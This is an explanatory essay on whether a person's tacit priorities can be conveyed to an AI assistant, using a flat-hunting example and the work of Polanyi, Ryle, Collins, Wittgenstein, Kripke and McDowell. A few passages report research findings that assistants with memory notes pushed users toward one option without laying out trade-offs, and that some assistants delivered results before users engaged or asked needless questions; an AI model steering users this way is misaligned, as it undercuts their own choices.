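# Tacit knowledge and the limits of prompting: whether a person's own priorities can be communicated to an AI system

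## What it would take to tell an assistant your priorities

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. People use assistants to answer questions and draft letters, and increasingly to choose things for them, such as a hotel or a train. Choosing for someone requires some knowledge of what that person cares about and how much. A lot of this knowledge is hard to put into a message, and some writers doubt that a person can convey it to a machine at all.

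Suppose a person is choosing between two flats. Flat A costs 1,100 euros a month and has a 40-minute commute. Flat B costs 1,300 euros a month and has a 20-minute commute. The person asks an assistant to pick one and writes only "rent matters twice as much as commute".

This instruction is less exact than it sounds because it has no units, and it can favour either flat depending on which units the reader supplies. The assistant needs the person's *personal weighting* of rent against commute, which is how much of one they would give up for some amount of the other. Here, that means knowing whether they would pay 200 euros more each month for a commute 20 minutes shorter. The person may well know the answer when looking at the two listings, but still not know how to write a rule that would cover the next pair.

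### How information about a person reaches a model

The simplest way to communicate priorities is through the *prompt*, the text that a language model receives at the time of use. It includes the request and any standing instructions the person has saved. If it contains nothing about the person, the model can only rely on what people in general tend to want.

A prompt can also contain examples. The flat-hunter could paste in six pairs of flats, marking the preferred one in each, and the model could work from the pattern without anyone having to name it. Software can gather similar material automatically. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised language models, includes methods that search a user's history for relevant snippets, by shared words or similar meaning, and add them to the prompt. The selected records can differ between requests, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics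 and AI* (2026) points out, so the model may not always receive the same information about a person.

Stored memory notes carry information from one conversation to later ones. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems that have adopted some form of lasting memory. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that condenses long histories into a short text that people can read. Such notes still rely on words, although the person did not have to find those words.

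Such notes can have unintended effects. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave several models 20 scenarios, each involving a choice. An answer counted as "directive" if both judges agreed that it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. Between 0 and 3% of answers were directive with a neutral memory, compared with 3 to 38%, depending on the model, with a stored preference for short answers. In the case of the flats, a note about answer length could lead an assistant to recommend flat A without mentioning what the person would be giving up.

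Records of behaviour include the listings a person opened, saved or dismissed, and the edits they made to a draft. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. It notes that explicit preferences are often highly informative but sparse. Weightings that a system estimates from behaviour are *inferred weightings*. The behaviour records can go into the prompt unchanged, a program can condense them into a memory note, or developers can train a model on them.

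Developers can train a model further on one person's data, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) so that the prompt doesn't have to describe the person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods need a lot of data from each user, risk overfitting (learning the accidents of a small sample), and require considerably more computing than prompting or retrieval. Someone who moves house every few years produces very little data about how they choose a home.

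### What "it cannot be communicated" can mean

Of these routes, only a written instruction requires the person to find the words. This matters because people who say that a priority cannot be communicated may mean that the person cannot state it unaided, that no words can state it, or that nothing can convey it, including examples and behaviour. The last claim implies the other two. But a person's inability to state a priority unaided does not show that no words can state it, and a priority that no words can state might still be conveyed by examples or behaviour.

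Suppose the flat-hunter has turned down three flats and cannot say why. A friend who came to the viewings points out that all three were on the ground floor, and the flat-hunter immediately recognises that as the reason. The priority can be stated in a short sentence, even though the flat-hunter could not state it without help.

According to La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*, Monumental AI, a Dutch start-up that builds bricklaying robots, interviewed bricklayers and got answers like "I've always done it like that". Hours of video then showed that the bricklayers vibrate the hand slightly as they press a brick into the mortar, which helps the mortar enter the brick's pores and strengthens the bond. Once the company had seen the movement, it could describe it, and it designed its robots to reproduce it. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi set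 out his view that people know things they cannot tell. He accepts that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but says such studies are always incomplete because a learner must still discover the knack of coordinating the acts.

Reports that an expert cannot explain something also need checking. People who sort day-old chicks by sex are a stock example. *Tacit knowledge* (Thornton, 2020) reports that these chick-sexers often learned with diagrams they later outgrew, and that they had to judge immediately because handling the chick changed the visual cue. This corrects a well-known account, which implies that they had no idea how they did it. An expert who decides in a second and no longer needs the diagram can easily seem never to have had anything to explain.

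In other cases, people can't describe what they have in mind but can convey it by choosing examples. People who want a particular haircut often bring a photograph, because asking for "short, but not too short" has gotten them the wrong cut before. Faces are the clearest case. Polanyi observes that any description of a person will usually fit millions of others, so the British police of his day had witnesses pick the nearest matches from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. With some newer systems, witnesses don't describe features at all. EvoFIT, for example, presents grids of 18 whole faces, and the witness only has to recognise a likeness. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* cites research finding that this whole-face approach produces better likenesses of the perpetrator.

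A person's choices among examples can reveal their priorities only about things the examples show. Polanyi describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Similarly, if the flat listings leave out street noise, no number of choices between them will reveal how much the person would pay for quiet.

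Whether something can be put into words also depends on who will read them. If a photograph of a face were written out as a long list of numbers, a computer could rebuild the image from it, but a barber couldn't use it. A priority is *articulable* to a given reader if someone can express it in words that reader can use, so the priorities articulable to a language model may differ from those articulable to a barber.

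Knowledge that cannot be put into words may still be conveyed in some other way, though it is easy to assume otherwise. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia valódi veszélye* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises an argument by the computer scientist Peter Denning about *tacit knowledge*, the knowledge that people use but cannot, or do not, state. Denning holds that much of it is hard to turn into signs or numbers, and that nobody yet knows how to pass it to an AI system. Part of his evidence is Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to record common sense in a form computers could process. After 40 years its database had 25 million entries, but Denning thinks even this was not enough for expert systems to use background knowledge as people do.

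Cyc is good evidence that common sense is hard to write down, but much weaker evidence about a different method, learning from examples. La Nación cites Enrique Ide of the Spanish business school IESE, who notes that AI can find patterns in data that humans cannot describe. The newspaper gives face recognition and chess as activities that AI systems mastered without explicit teaching. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) similarly argues that some forms of tacit knowledge have clearly entered AI systems, since understanding ordinary language depends on them, but that it is unclear whether all forms can.

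Denning is more convincing when he says that the background to any situation is practically endless, because each situation refers back to earlier ones. That would limit what any finite set of examples could convey. But the model already contains rough information about why people dislike long commutes, so the flat-hunter only has to convey how they differ from the average person, not a whole culture. Experiments are needed to find out whether a handful of examples can do that.

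### Things left out of a prompt

People may leave something out of a prompt for reasons that have little to do with tacit knowledge. For example, someone might ask an assistant to order dinner for six and forget to mention that one guest has a nut allergy. Everyone at the table could state that fact, and one more sentence in the prompt would supply it.

A preference that the person could state if asked is only slightly harder to communicate. The flat-hunter may want a bathtub but not have thought to say so. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) mainly tests assistants with a passive user who only answers their questions. In a variant, the user also sees a preliminary summary at each turn and can ask for changes. Most models could produce high-quality personalised results once the preferences were revealed. The paper still considers this variant impractical for ordinary use,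 because real users rarely stay that engaged or that aware of their own preferences.

A flat-hunter weighing rent against commute may have no answer when asked how many euros a minute is worth, or may invent one to be polite. Yet the same person may choose between two listings in seconds. Research on shopping assistants has found a similar problem. According to *Beyond expert users* (2026), users cannot simply answer questions about product features as if filling in a form, and some features are easier to answer questions about than others. The paper therefore tests whether an assistant can give people the context they need to form a preference.

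Sometimes a person has not yet formed a preference. *AcCoRD* (2026) uses the term "triggered preference" for one that a user forms only when the assistant brings up relevant information. For example, the flat-hunter may form a strong view about bars only on learning that flat B is above one, so a direct question at the start could not have revealed that view.

So an assistant that asks more questions will find out about the allergy and probably the bathtub, but may learn no more about the weighting. Asking more can also make the assistant less useful. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two systems trained to work with users over several turns. One frequently delivered a polished result before the user had engaged with the decisions behind it. The other tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary questions, which delayed any useful help. This was a qualitative comparison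 on a set of scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how common either fault is.

### What would count as success

Communication has succeeded if the assistant chooses in new cases as the person would on reflection.

The cases have to be new because an assistant can repeat a choice it was given without learning how the person weighed the options. A better test is to ask it to choose between flat A and a new flat C, at 1,200 euros and 35 minutes. They also have to be cases where people differ. Almost everyone will take a flat that is both cheaper and nearer, so an assistant can predict that choice without knowing anything about this person. For the same reason, it helps to run the model without any information about the user, as *VIBE-Bench* does for its baseline, and see how much the information adds.

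"On reflection" rules out taking the person's first reaction as the answer. Jo and colleagues describe "false satisfaction", in which an interaction feels successful at the time but undermines the user's longer-term goals. The flat-hunter may be delighted with flat A's rent at first, then grow sick of the commute. Past clicks are no more reliable than first reactions, since people click in a hurry.

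Reflection is difficult to observe, so any test has to use substitutes, such as asking the person again a week later or after a trial journey in the rush hour. An early suggestion from an AI system can also shape what the user thinks afterwards, which the same paper calls anchoring. If an assistant names flat A first, the person may agree because of the suggestion, and their agreement then seems to confirm the assistant's choice. The person should therefore decide before seeing the assistant's answer. Jo and colleagues also stress that people often work out what they want during a task. While a weighting is still forming, there may be no single choice that the person would reach on reflection, and more than one answer from the assistant could be acceptable.

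The standard does not require the flat-hunter to state the weighting, or the model to contain a figure in euros per minute. If two weightings led to the same choice in every possible case, the assistant would not need to tell them apart. Meeting the standard also does not settle who should decide. *Remembered as Brief* starts from the view that an assistant should leave value-laden choices to the user, and a flat-hunter who has conveyed their priorities perfectly may still want to compare both flats and choose for themselves.

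## Tacit knowledge and its kinds

People who doubt that a prompt can convey someone's priorities usually draw on Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and his earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes how people acquire such knowledge and pass it on. *Kłopoty z wiedzą niejawną (tacit knowledge)*, a Polish study of the concept, notes that the phrase "tacit knowledge" occurs only twice in *Personal Knowledge*, with a different meaning each time. Polanyi preferred "tacit knowing", which fits his account better because he was describing something people do.

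### Attending to the whole

A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular adjustments to stay upright. Polanyi calls the awareness of the ride focal and the awareness of the adjustments subsidiary. Tool use works the same way. A blindfolded person feeling their way with a stick at first feels it jerking against their hand, but with practice they feel the objects at its far end instead. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi calls the clues a person relies on the proximal term and whatever they attend to the distal term, and tacit knowing is the act of joining the two.

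His argument that people know things they cannot tell runs roughly like this:

1. When people perform a skill or recognise a whole, they rely on many particulars while attending to the whole.
2. Nobody can rely on a particular in this way and, at the same moment, attend to it for its own sake. A player who looks at the bat misses the ball.
3. People can say what they are attending to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they only rely on.
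4. So people know things that they cannot tell.

Someone viewing a flat focuses on it as a place to live. They may be relying on the kitchen light, the width of the stairs and the road noise without focusing on any of them, so they come away with a firm opinion that they explain poorly.

This argument supports the claim that a person cannot state a weighting unaided. It doesn't show that the weighting can't be put into words, because the second premise concerns a single moment. After the viewing, the flat-hunter can attend to the light or the stairs, and Polanyi accepts that doing so makes the knowledge less tacit.

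The experiments he cites fit this reading. Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon anticipated the shock when those syllables appeared, yet named the wrong syllables when asked. In a related experiment, some participants avoided the shocks consciously. In an experiment by Hefferline and his colleagues, participants learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel, so they could not have reported it however hard they tried. The researchers could describe the twitch because they had amplified the muscle's electrical signals a million times.

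Polanyi has another argument that seems to show that words always fall short, but it gives no reason to think that priorities are harder to state than anything else. Explaining what a word means must at some point involve pointing at examples, and the learner has to work out which feature the teacher has in mind. A learner who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher did not manage to tell them. If the flat-hunter stands in a side street and says "quiet, like this", a friend still has to work out whether that means no traffic, thick walls or no bars. People learning "bedroom" and "balcony" face the same problem, yet these words are used in messages every day without trouble. The argument also takes for granted that learners often work out the right feature. Wittgenstein took the problem much further in his remarks on following a rule.

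### Maxims and examples

Skilled people can usually offer some rules for what they do, which Polanyi calls maxims. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* reproduced in *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he holds that maxims can guide only someone who can integrate them into a practical knowledge of the art. Applying a maxim correctly is part of the skill it describes. "Don't pay for space you won't use" is sound advice on renting, but following it requires knowing whether a spare room will go unused, which may depend on how often your mother visits. Many standing instructions to AI assistants are maxims in this sense. For example, someone who saves "keep emails short" does not want the assistant to write two lines to a colleague whose father has died.

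Polanyi thought that learners pick up from examples what their teachers cannot put into words. He used the word "connoisseurship" for a largely tacit skill of judging things, such as the quality of a wine. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his remark that apprentices unconsciously pick up even those rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". Héder's *Knowing your robot* (2026) retells an example from Polanyi's medical training. A professor of radiology could not explicitly describe what to look for in a lung X-ray, and talked in terms that seemed vague. His students learned anyway as he pointed things out. They proved it by finding the right features in new images, for which the teachers had confirmed the findings but not shared them.

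That is much the same test as choosing correctly between new flats. Polanyi is also hard to cite for the view that nothing can convey a tacit priority, because his account depends on people passing on tacit knowledge through examples. But his apprentices watch a master at work, and six pairs of flats in a prompt provide much less to learn from.

### Knowing how and knowing facts

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already argued, in his 1945 address "Knowing How and Knowing That", that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about it. He rejected the view that doing something intelligently means first considering the relevant propositions (statements that are true or false) and then acting on them. People can also consider propositions well or badly, since they can pick an irrelevant one or apply a relevant one stupidly. If doing this intelligently required considering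 further propositions about how to do it, the same requirement would apply to those, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act.

He also imagined a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly.

In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reply that the regress only starts if using knowledge always requires a separate act of considering it, which they deny. A person who turns a doorknob and pushes is using their knowledge that this opens the door, without stopping to think about it. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. You must also know this under a "practical mode of presentation", which means thinking of the method in a way tied to doing it.

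To make this less mysterious, they describe a man who looks in a mirror, mistakes it for a window, and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. He knows that *that man's* trousers are on fire. When he realises that he is looking at himself, he reaches for water. On their account, he has learned no new fact but now thinks of the same fact in a new way.

Written instructions remain useful on either view. If Ryle is right, a reader must already be able to apply statements, because no list of statements can give them that ability. The tips that did not help his weak chess player might help a strong one a great deal, and a capable assistant can likewise learn a lot from a short instruction.

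If Stanley and Williamson are right, the flat-hunter knows a fact that a sentence can state. The sentence may still fail to pass on the practical way of thinking that goes with it, just as pointing at a cyclist and saying "that's how you do it" doesn't make anyone able to ride. For many weightings this hardly matters. An assistant choosing between flats A and B needs to know that this person would pay 200 euros more a month to save 20 minutes. It can use that fact without grasping it in any special way, and without the flat-hunter's ability to walk round a flat and sense whether they could live there. That ability matters when the assistant has to make the judgement itself, for instance when deciding from photographs whether a kitchen is light enough.

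### The laser and Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying scientists who were trying to copy one another's equipment. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories that wanted to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success.

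Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain that the written sources left out how to position the laser's capacitor, which was heavy and about the size of a car battery. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. The laser then failed because the long lead had too much inductance (opposition to changes in current). People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could do this without knowing why it helped, and scientists only later described the difference in terms of inductance.

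Collins uses the term *relational* tacit knowledge for knowledge that somebody could state but nobody has, because of the circumstances of the people involved. Experts may be keeping it secret, may not realise that a newcomer lacks it, or may never have noticed what they do. Collins and Thorne add that a science never runs out of such knowledge, because people keep inventing practices that nobody has yet described.

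*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and cycling is the usual example. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) reports Collins's view that the physics of riding a bicycle is fully explicable in principle, and that people cannot use the rules only because they can't calculate fast enough. The paper disagrees, holding that such knowledge is impossible to write down, whatever recording tools and computing power become available. Héder notes that robots can now perform tasks like riding a bicycle, but this doesn't settle the dispute. A robot that balances by applying equations would support Collins's view. If it learned to balance by trial and error, its designers may be no more able than a human cyclist to write down how it is done.

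*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by taking part. A greeting, for example, has to change with the situation, unlike a salute, which anyone can reproduce by repeating the movement. The same greeting gesture can come across as friendly, hostile or mad. Collins thinks nobody knows how to make this kind of knowledge explicit.

Collins's example from science is a paper in which a physics professor attacked the accepted way of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to a small group of specialists. One of them called it professionally done, but the respondents recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. Collins compiled eight reasons for this, seven of which the physicists had reported themselves. They had never heard of the journal, for example, and the paper and journal kept citing the same small circle of people.

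Collins and Thorne describe these criteria as almost entirely tacit. The physicists had just put the criteria into words, but how to apply them remains tacit. For example, Collins and Thorne ask where a limit on self-citation would fall, and whether their own paper, which cites Collins a great deal, would meet it. The criteria are maxims in Polanyi's sense, and physicists learn to apply them over years of talking to other physicists.

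### Saying "like this"

Polanyi's slogan defines the tacit by what people cannot tell, so much depends on what counts as telling, as Thornton observes in *tacit knowledge*. Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton develop the point in their book *Tacit Knowledge* (2014). They argue that people can't put everything they know into general terms that make sense in any setting, but that someone in the right setting can articulate any of it, if necessary by demonstrating. For example, a joiner who can't write down how to hold a plane can pick one up and say "like this", which would be useless in a manual but answers the question of an apprentice at the bench.

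Knowledge is *codifiable* if someone can write it as a finite set of rules that settles new cases without further judgement. Gascoigne and Thornton argue that tacit knowledge can be articulated but not codified.

Polanyi could answer that the apprentice must still work out which feature of the grip matters, so the joiner has left something untold. The disagreement is partly about the word "tell", since both sides accept that the apprentice learns and that a manual would not have been enough. Gascoigne and Thornton's version is more useful for thinking about prompts because it focuses on whether the person and the reader have the same thing in front of them. The flat-hunter can paste in a photograph and write "a kitchen like this", if the assistant accepts images. Writing "not noisy like this" doesn't help an assistant that has never heard the bin lorry outside flat B at six in the morning.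 A recording might solve that, if the assistant can process sound.

### Which kind is a personal weighting?

Much of a personal weighting is merely untold. The flat-hunter who turned down three ground-floor flats without knowing why was like a scientist who had always used a short lead. The trade-off rate, such as how many euros of monthly rent a minute of commute is worth, may be untold because nobody has ever offered this person a commute 20 minutes shorter for an extra 200 euros a month.

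Other parts of a person's priorities depend on their body. Standing on a train for 40 minutes is harder on someone with a bad knee, and traffic noise bothers a light sleeper more. But an assistant doesn't have to feel the pain in the knee to choose a flat for someone. Cycling is hard to teach in words because the learner has to perform it, and choosing a flat doesn't require that kind of physical skill. The body matters more to what the person can know in advance. Someone who has always walked to work may have to try the train for a week before they can tell the assistant how much weight to give the commute.

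Much tacit knowledge also comes from shared culture. "A safe area" and "a reasonable rent" mean different things in Naples and Oslo, and speakers expect listeners to know the local meaning. A language model has probably absorbed much of this, but the customs of small groups are harder to find in text. A Friday deadline may mean Monday morning in one office and Friday at noon in another, and newcomers find out by getting it wrong. An assistant that has to decide which deadline may slip needs to know this. An employee could often explain it in a sentence if they realised the assistant didn't know, so some knowledge that looks collective is also just unstated.

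Knowledge of one's own priorities doesn't seem to be a fourth kind of tacit knowledge. Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what makes it hard to state, and a weighting isn't hard to state just because only one person has it. But people are less likely to find words for a weighting that nobody else shares. Several laboratories wanted a TEA laser, so several groups had reason to compare the ones that worked with the ones that didn't. The flat-hunter may have chosen a flat five times in their life, and nobody else has much reason to develop a vocabulary for their weighting.

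### Machine learning as a test of Polanyi

The economist David Autor named "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment. Traditional automation requires a programmer to write out the steps of a task, so tasks that people can do but not describe are hard to automate. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced so much routine clerical and production work while leaving people to do abstract work, such as management, and manual work, such as cleaning. He also discussed machine learning as a way around the problem, since a system that learns from examples doesn't need a programmer who knows the steps.

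In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games, so DeepMind's programmers did not have to write down strong players' feel for a position, which the players themselves cannot fully explain.

Results like AlphaGo's refute the idea that machines cannot acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words. They fit Polanyi's view of how apprentices learn, because examples succeeded where explanations had not. They don't show whether anyone can put the knowledge into words afterwards. If *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) is right, language models may do this better than the experts. The results are weak evidence about whether a machine can learn one person's priorities, because AlphaGo had vast numbers of games to learn from.

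Success with examples can also tempt developers to use them for everything. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, complained of this in "Polanyi's Revenge" (2021), a column in Communications of the ACM. He agreed that learning from data was the right approach to tasks such as face recognition, where people have no explicit theory to hand over, but he objected to using it where people do have one. He cited a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although simple rules govern the puzzle. He also cited companies that turn their written procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. He compared this to a new employee who refuses all advice on how the company works and insists on learning by watching.

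Assistants that take plain-language instructions address part of this complaint, but it still applies to a service that tries to infer a nut allergy from fifty dinner orders instead of asking. Systems can also learn the wrong thing from data. Kambhampati describes a commercial melanoma detector that was misled by surgical markings on the skin next to harmless moles. Similarly, a system might infer that someone prefers white walls when the flats they saved all have them only because one agency took the photographs.

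Whether a system that learns from examples has tacit knowledge itself depends heavily on the definition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have it in a sense that she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. On his account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that guides its behaviour, even though the system contains no written version of the rule. He sets three conditions:

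- The system's inputs and outputs must have a meaning.
- Inputs with a similar meaning must share a property that determines how the system processes them.
- One internal mechanism must handle all of those inputs.

A system that had separately memorised the answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" would fail, even if both answers were right.

Davies denied that neural networks of the relevant type could qualify, because the same word produces a different pattern of activity in each context, as "coffee" does in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns are enough. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and she thinks this can allow the same mechanism to process related inputs.

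Budding cites as evidence an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a few of a model's stored associations, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The changes mostly carried over to differently worded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits were imperfect, and GPT-J was an early model. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not reliably show where a model stores a fact. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article in her university's news site, Cursor, Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge of this sort is a limited form of knowledge.

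None of this evidence concerns preferences, but Davies's conditions suggest a demanding test of whether an assistant has learned how someone weighs rent against commute. If one mechanism handles every such choice, altering it should shift all of them together. If the assistant had only memorised the choices for six pairs of flats, altering its record of one pair would leave its other five answers unchanged.

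Héder claims more broadly that autonomous robots and AI systems are tacit knowers, at least on the level of animals. In his description, they coordinate their actions from a centre, have properties that their parts lack, and have little or no ability to explain what they know. He rejects Collins's earlier view that computers have only explicit knowledge, because program code expresses what the programmer knows. Language models fit his description imperfectly because they will explain any choice at length, although the explanation may have little to do with how they chose.

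Collins and Thorne are more sceptical. Physicists develop the judgement to ignore a fringe paper through conversation within small, closed groups, while language models learn mostly from writing. They argue that a model may suddenly start to solve a puzzle it used to fail because people have since written down the solution. *More problems of large language models* (2026) likewise traces 13 kinds of failure mainly to the models' sources of information.

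*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses Budding's paper alongside Collins and Thorne's, and the two do not contradict each other. Budding asks whether a model has a certain kind of internal structure, while Collins and Thorne ask what it has had the chance to learn. They accept that this could change, and imagine a model that joins a group of physicists and listens. They doubt that listening would be enough without a wider training in physics, which Collins himself still lacks after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers.

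An assistant that works for one person faces a smaller version of the same problem. A couple's understanding about money, or an office's custom about Fridays, also exists mainly in talk. However capable the assistant is, it will miss whatever people don't say or write somewhere it has access to. It could learn some of the office's customs by reading the staff's messages, if they agree, or one of them could tell it about Fridays.

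## Why no instruction fixes its own application

A person might tell an assistant that at their office "a Friday deadline means Monday morning". The assistant would still have to work out what to do when that Monday is a public holiday. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that every instruction leaves its reader with something to work out, even in arithmetic.

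### The pupil who adds 2

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out number series. When the teacher says "add 2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he passes every test up to 1000. Then the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

The teacher protests, but the pupil thinks he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does no good, because he agrees with all of them. Perhaps he naturally understands "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who responds to a pointing finger by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

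The teacher could say that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts that she did, but asks what this amounts to. She wasn't thinking of that step when she gave the order, or of 1868 after 1866, or of any of the infinitely many other steps. She can truthfully say that she would have answered "1002" if anyone had asked, much as someone might say "if he had fallen into the water, I would have jumped in".

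In one sense, a formula can determine every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* gives the example of y = 2x, which fixes the value of y for any given x, while y > 2x does not. This is a difference between the two formulas. It is a separate fact that people who have had the usual training all write down the same number when they use y = 2x.

Even if the pupil were given a better explanation, such as "always write the next number but one", he could take it differently after 1000, and he could do the same with any explanation of that explanation. This regress concerns interpretations, by which Wittgenstein means replacing one expression of a rule with another, whereas Ryle's concerned acts of thinking. Each interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets", because a reader has to apply the replacement too.

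This leads to the paradox in section 201. If any action can fit a rule under some interpretation, it can also conflict with the rule under another, so there would be no difference between following the rule and breaking it. Wittgenstein thinks the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. People do follow rules, so there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". A walker who comes to a signpost goes the way it points, without needing a second sign to explain the arrow. The walker has learned to react to signposts in this way, and there is a custom of using them.

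Communication therefore depends on people agreeing in their judgements as well as their definitions. Wittgenstein compares this to measurement, which is only possible because people who measure the same thing usually get much the same result. Two people might define "quiet" in the same words, but if they never agreed about which streets were quiet, the word would not help them look for a flat.

### Kripke's sceptic

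In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a more radical problem from these passages. He presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*).

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic says the right answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus". Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise.

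Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but he wants to know which fact about the person makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the candidates:

- **Past sums.** These fit both addition and quus.
- **A general rule the person has learned.** The sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule as well.
- **The answers the person is disposed to give.** These only cover numbers that a human brain can handle, and they include mistakes. If someone's dispositions settled what they meant, a person who always forgot to carry the one would never get a sum wrong. They would just mean something else by "plus".

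The "sceptical solution" in Kripke's book does without such a fact. People are entitled to say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple sums. Being able to say this helps them decide, for instance, which grocer to trust to count out five apples.

In 1983 David Lewis defended the naive answer to the sceptic. He argued that adding means carrying on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means changing what you do. Nothing about the person amounts to an intention to change at 57, so they mean addition. Lewis supported this with a theory that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are easier to mean. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or".

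Critics reply that it isn't obvious what makes one mathematical function more natural than another, and that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing possible functions. Still, Lewis's answer fits the way people write instructions. Someone writing a shopping list doesn't add a note to rule out quus, because readers don't consider it.

### "Prefer quiet over central"

Standing instructions about flats often have two reasonable readings. Suppose the flat-hunter saves the instruction "prefer quiet over central" after comparing three pairs of flats and choosing the quieter one each time. One assistant takes this to mean "always choose the quieter flat", while another takes it to mean "choose the quieter flat unless it is more than 20 minutes further from the centre". The table gives the night-time noise at the bedroom window in decibels and the travel time to the centre.

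| Pair | Quieter flat | More central flat | "Always the quieter" | "Unless more than 20 minutes further" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 45 dB, 20 min | 60 dB, 12 min | Quieter | Quieter |
| Seen | 42 dB, 25 min | 55 dB, 15 min | Quieter | Quieter |
| Seen | 48 dB, 18 min | 62 dB, 10 min | Quieter | Quieter |
| New | 40 dB, 50 min | 52 dB, 15 min | Quieter | More central |

Both readings fit the instruction and all three past choices, but they lead to different choices for the new pair. The flat-hunter could settle that choice by adding the 20-minute limit to the instruction. The assistant would then need to know whether to count the minutes by tram or by bicycle, and whether the limit still holds for a silent flat 21 minutes further out.

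Lewis's answer helps less here than it did with quus. "Always choose the quieter flat" is the simpler reading, but a friend of the flat-hunter would probably expect some limit, because few people would move an hour out of town for a flat that is only a few decibels quieter.

The flat-hunter also differs from the arithmetic teacher, who would have said "1002" at once. When asked about an extra 35 minutes, the flat-hunter may need to think, and may be surprised by their own answer. In that case, even the flat-hunter had not yet settled how the instruction applied to the new pair, so an assistant could not have worked it out by reading the instruction more carefully.

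### Whether a mature outlook can be written down

A longer instruction would settle more cases, but McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules, however carefully written, captures the moral outlook of a reasonably mature adult.

McDowell argues against the view that good judgement works like a proof, in which a person starts from a universal principle, adds a fact about the situation, and deduces what to do. His example is someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. The person's concern for their friends and their knowledge that this friend needs comfort explain the action. But other concerns could have moved them too, so we also need to explain why this concern did.

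A ranking of concerns would provide that explanation, but McDowell thinks nobody can fix one in advance for every situation. Instead, the person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. Sometimes the person doesn't weigh the competing considerations at all. McDowell says that for a courageous person, danger can be "silenced", so that it gives them no reason to run away.

For direct evidence, he appeals to experience. However subtle the code, he says, there will be cases where "mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong", even though one hasn't changed one's mind. Anyone who has left written instructions for a babysitter may recognise this.

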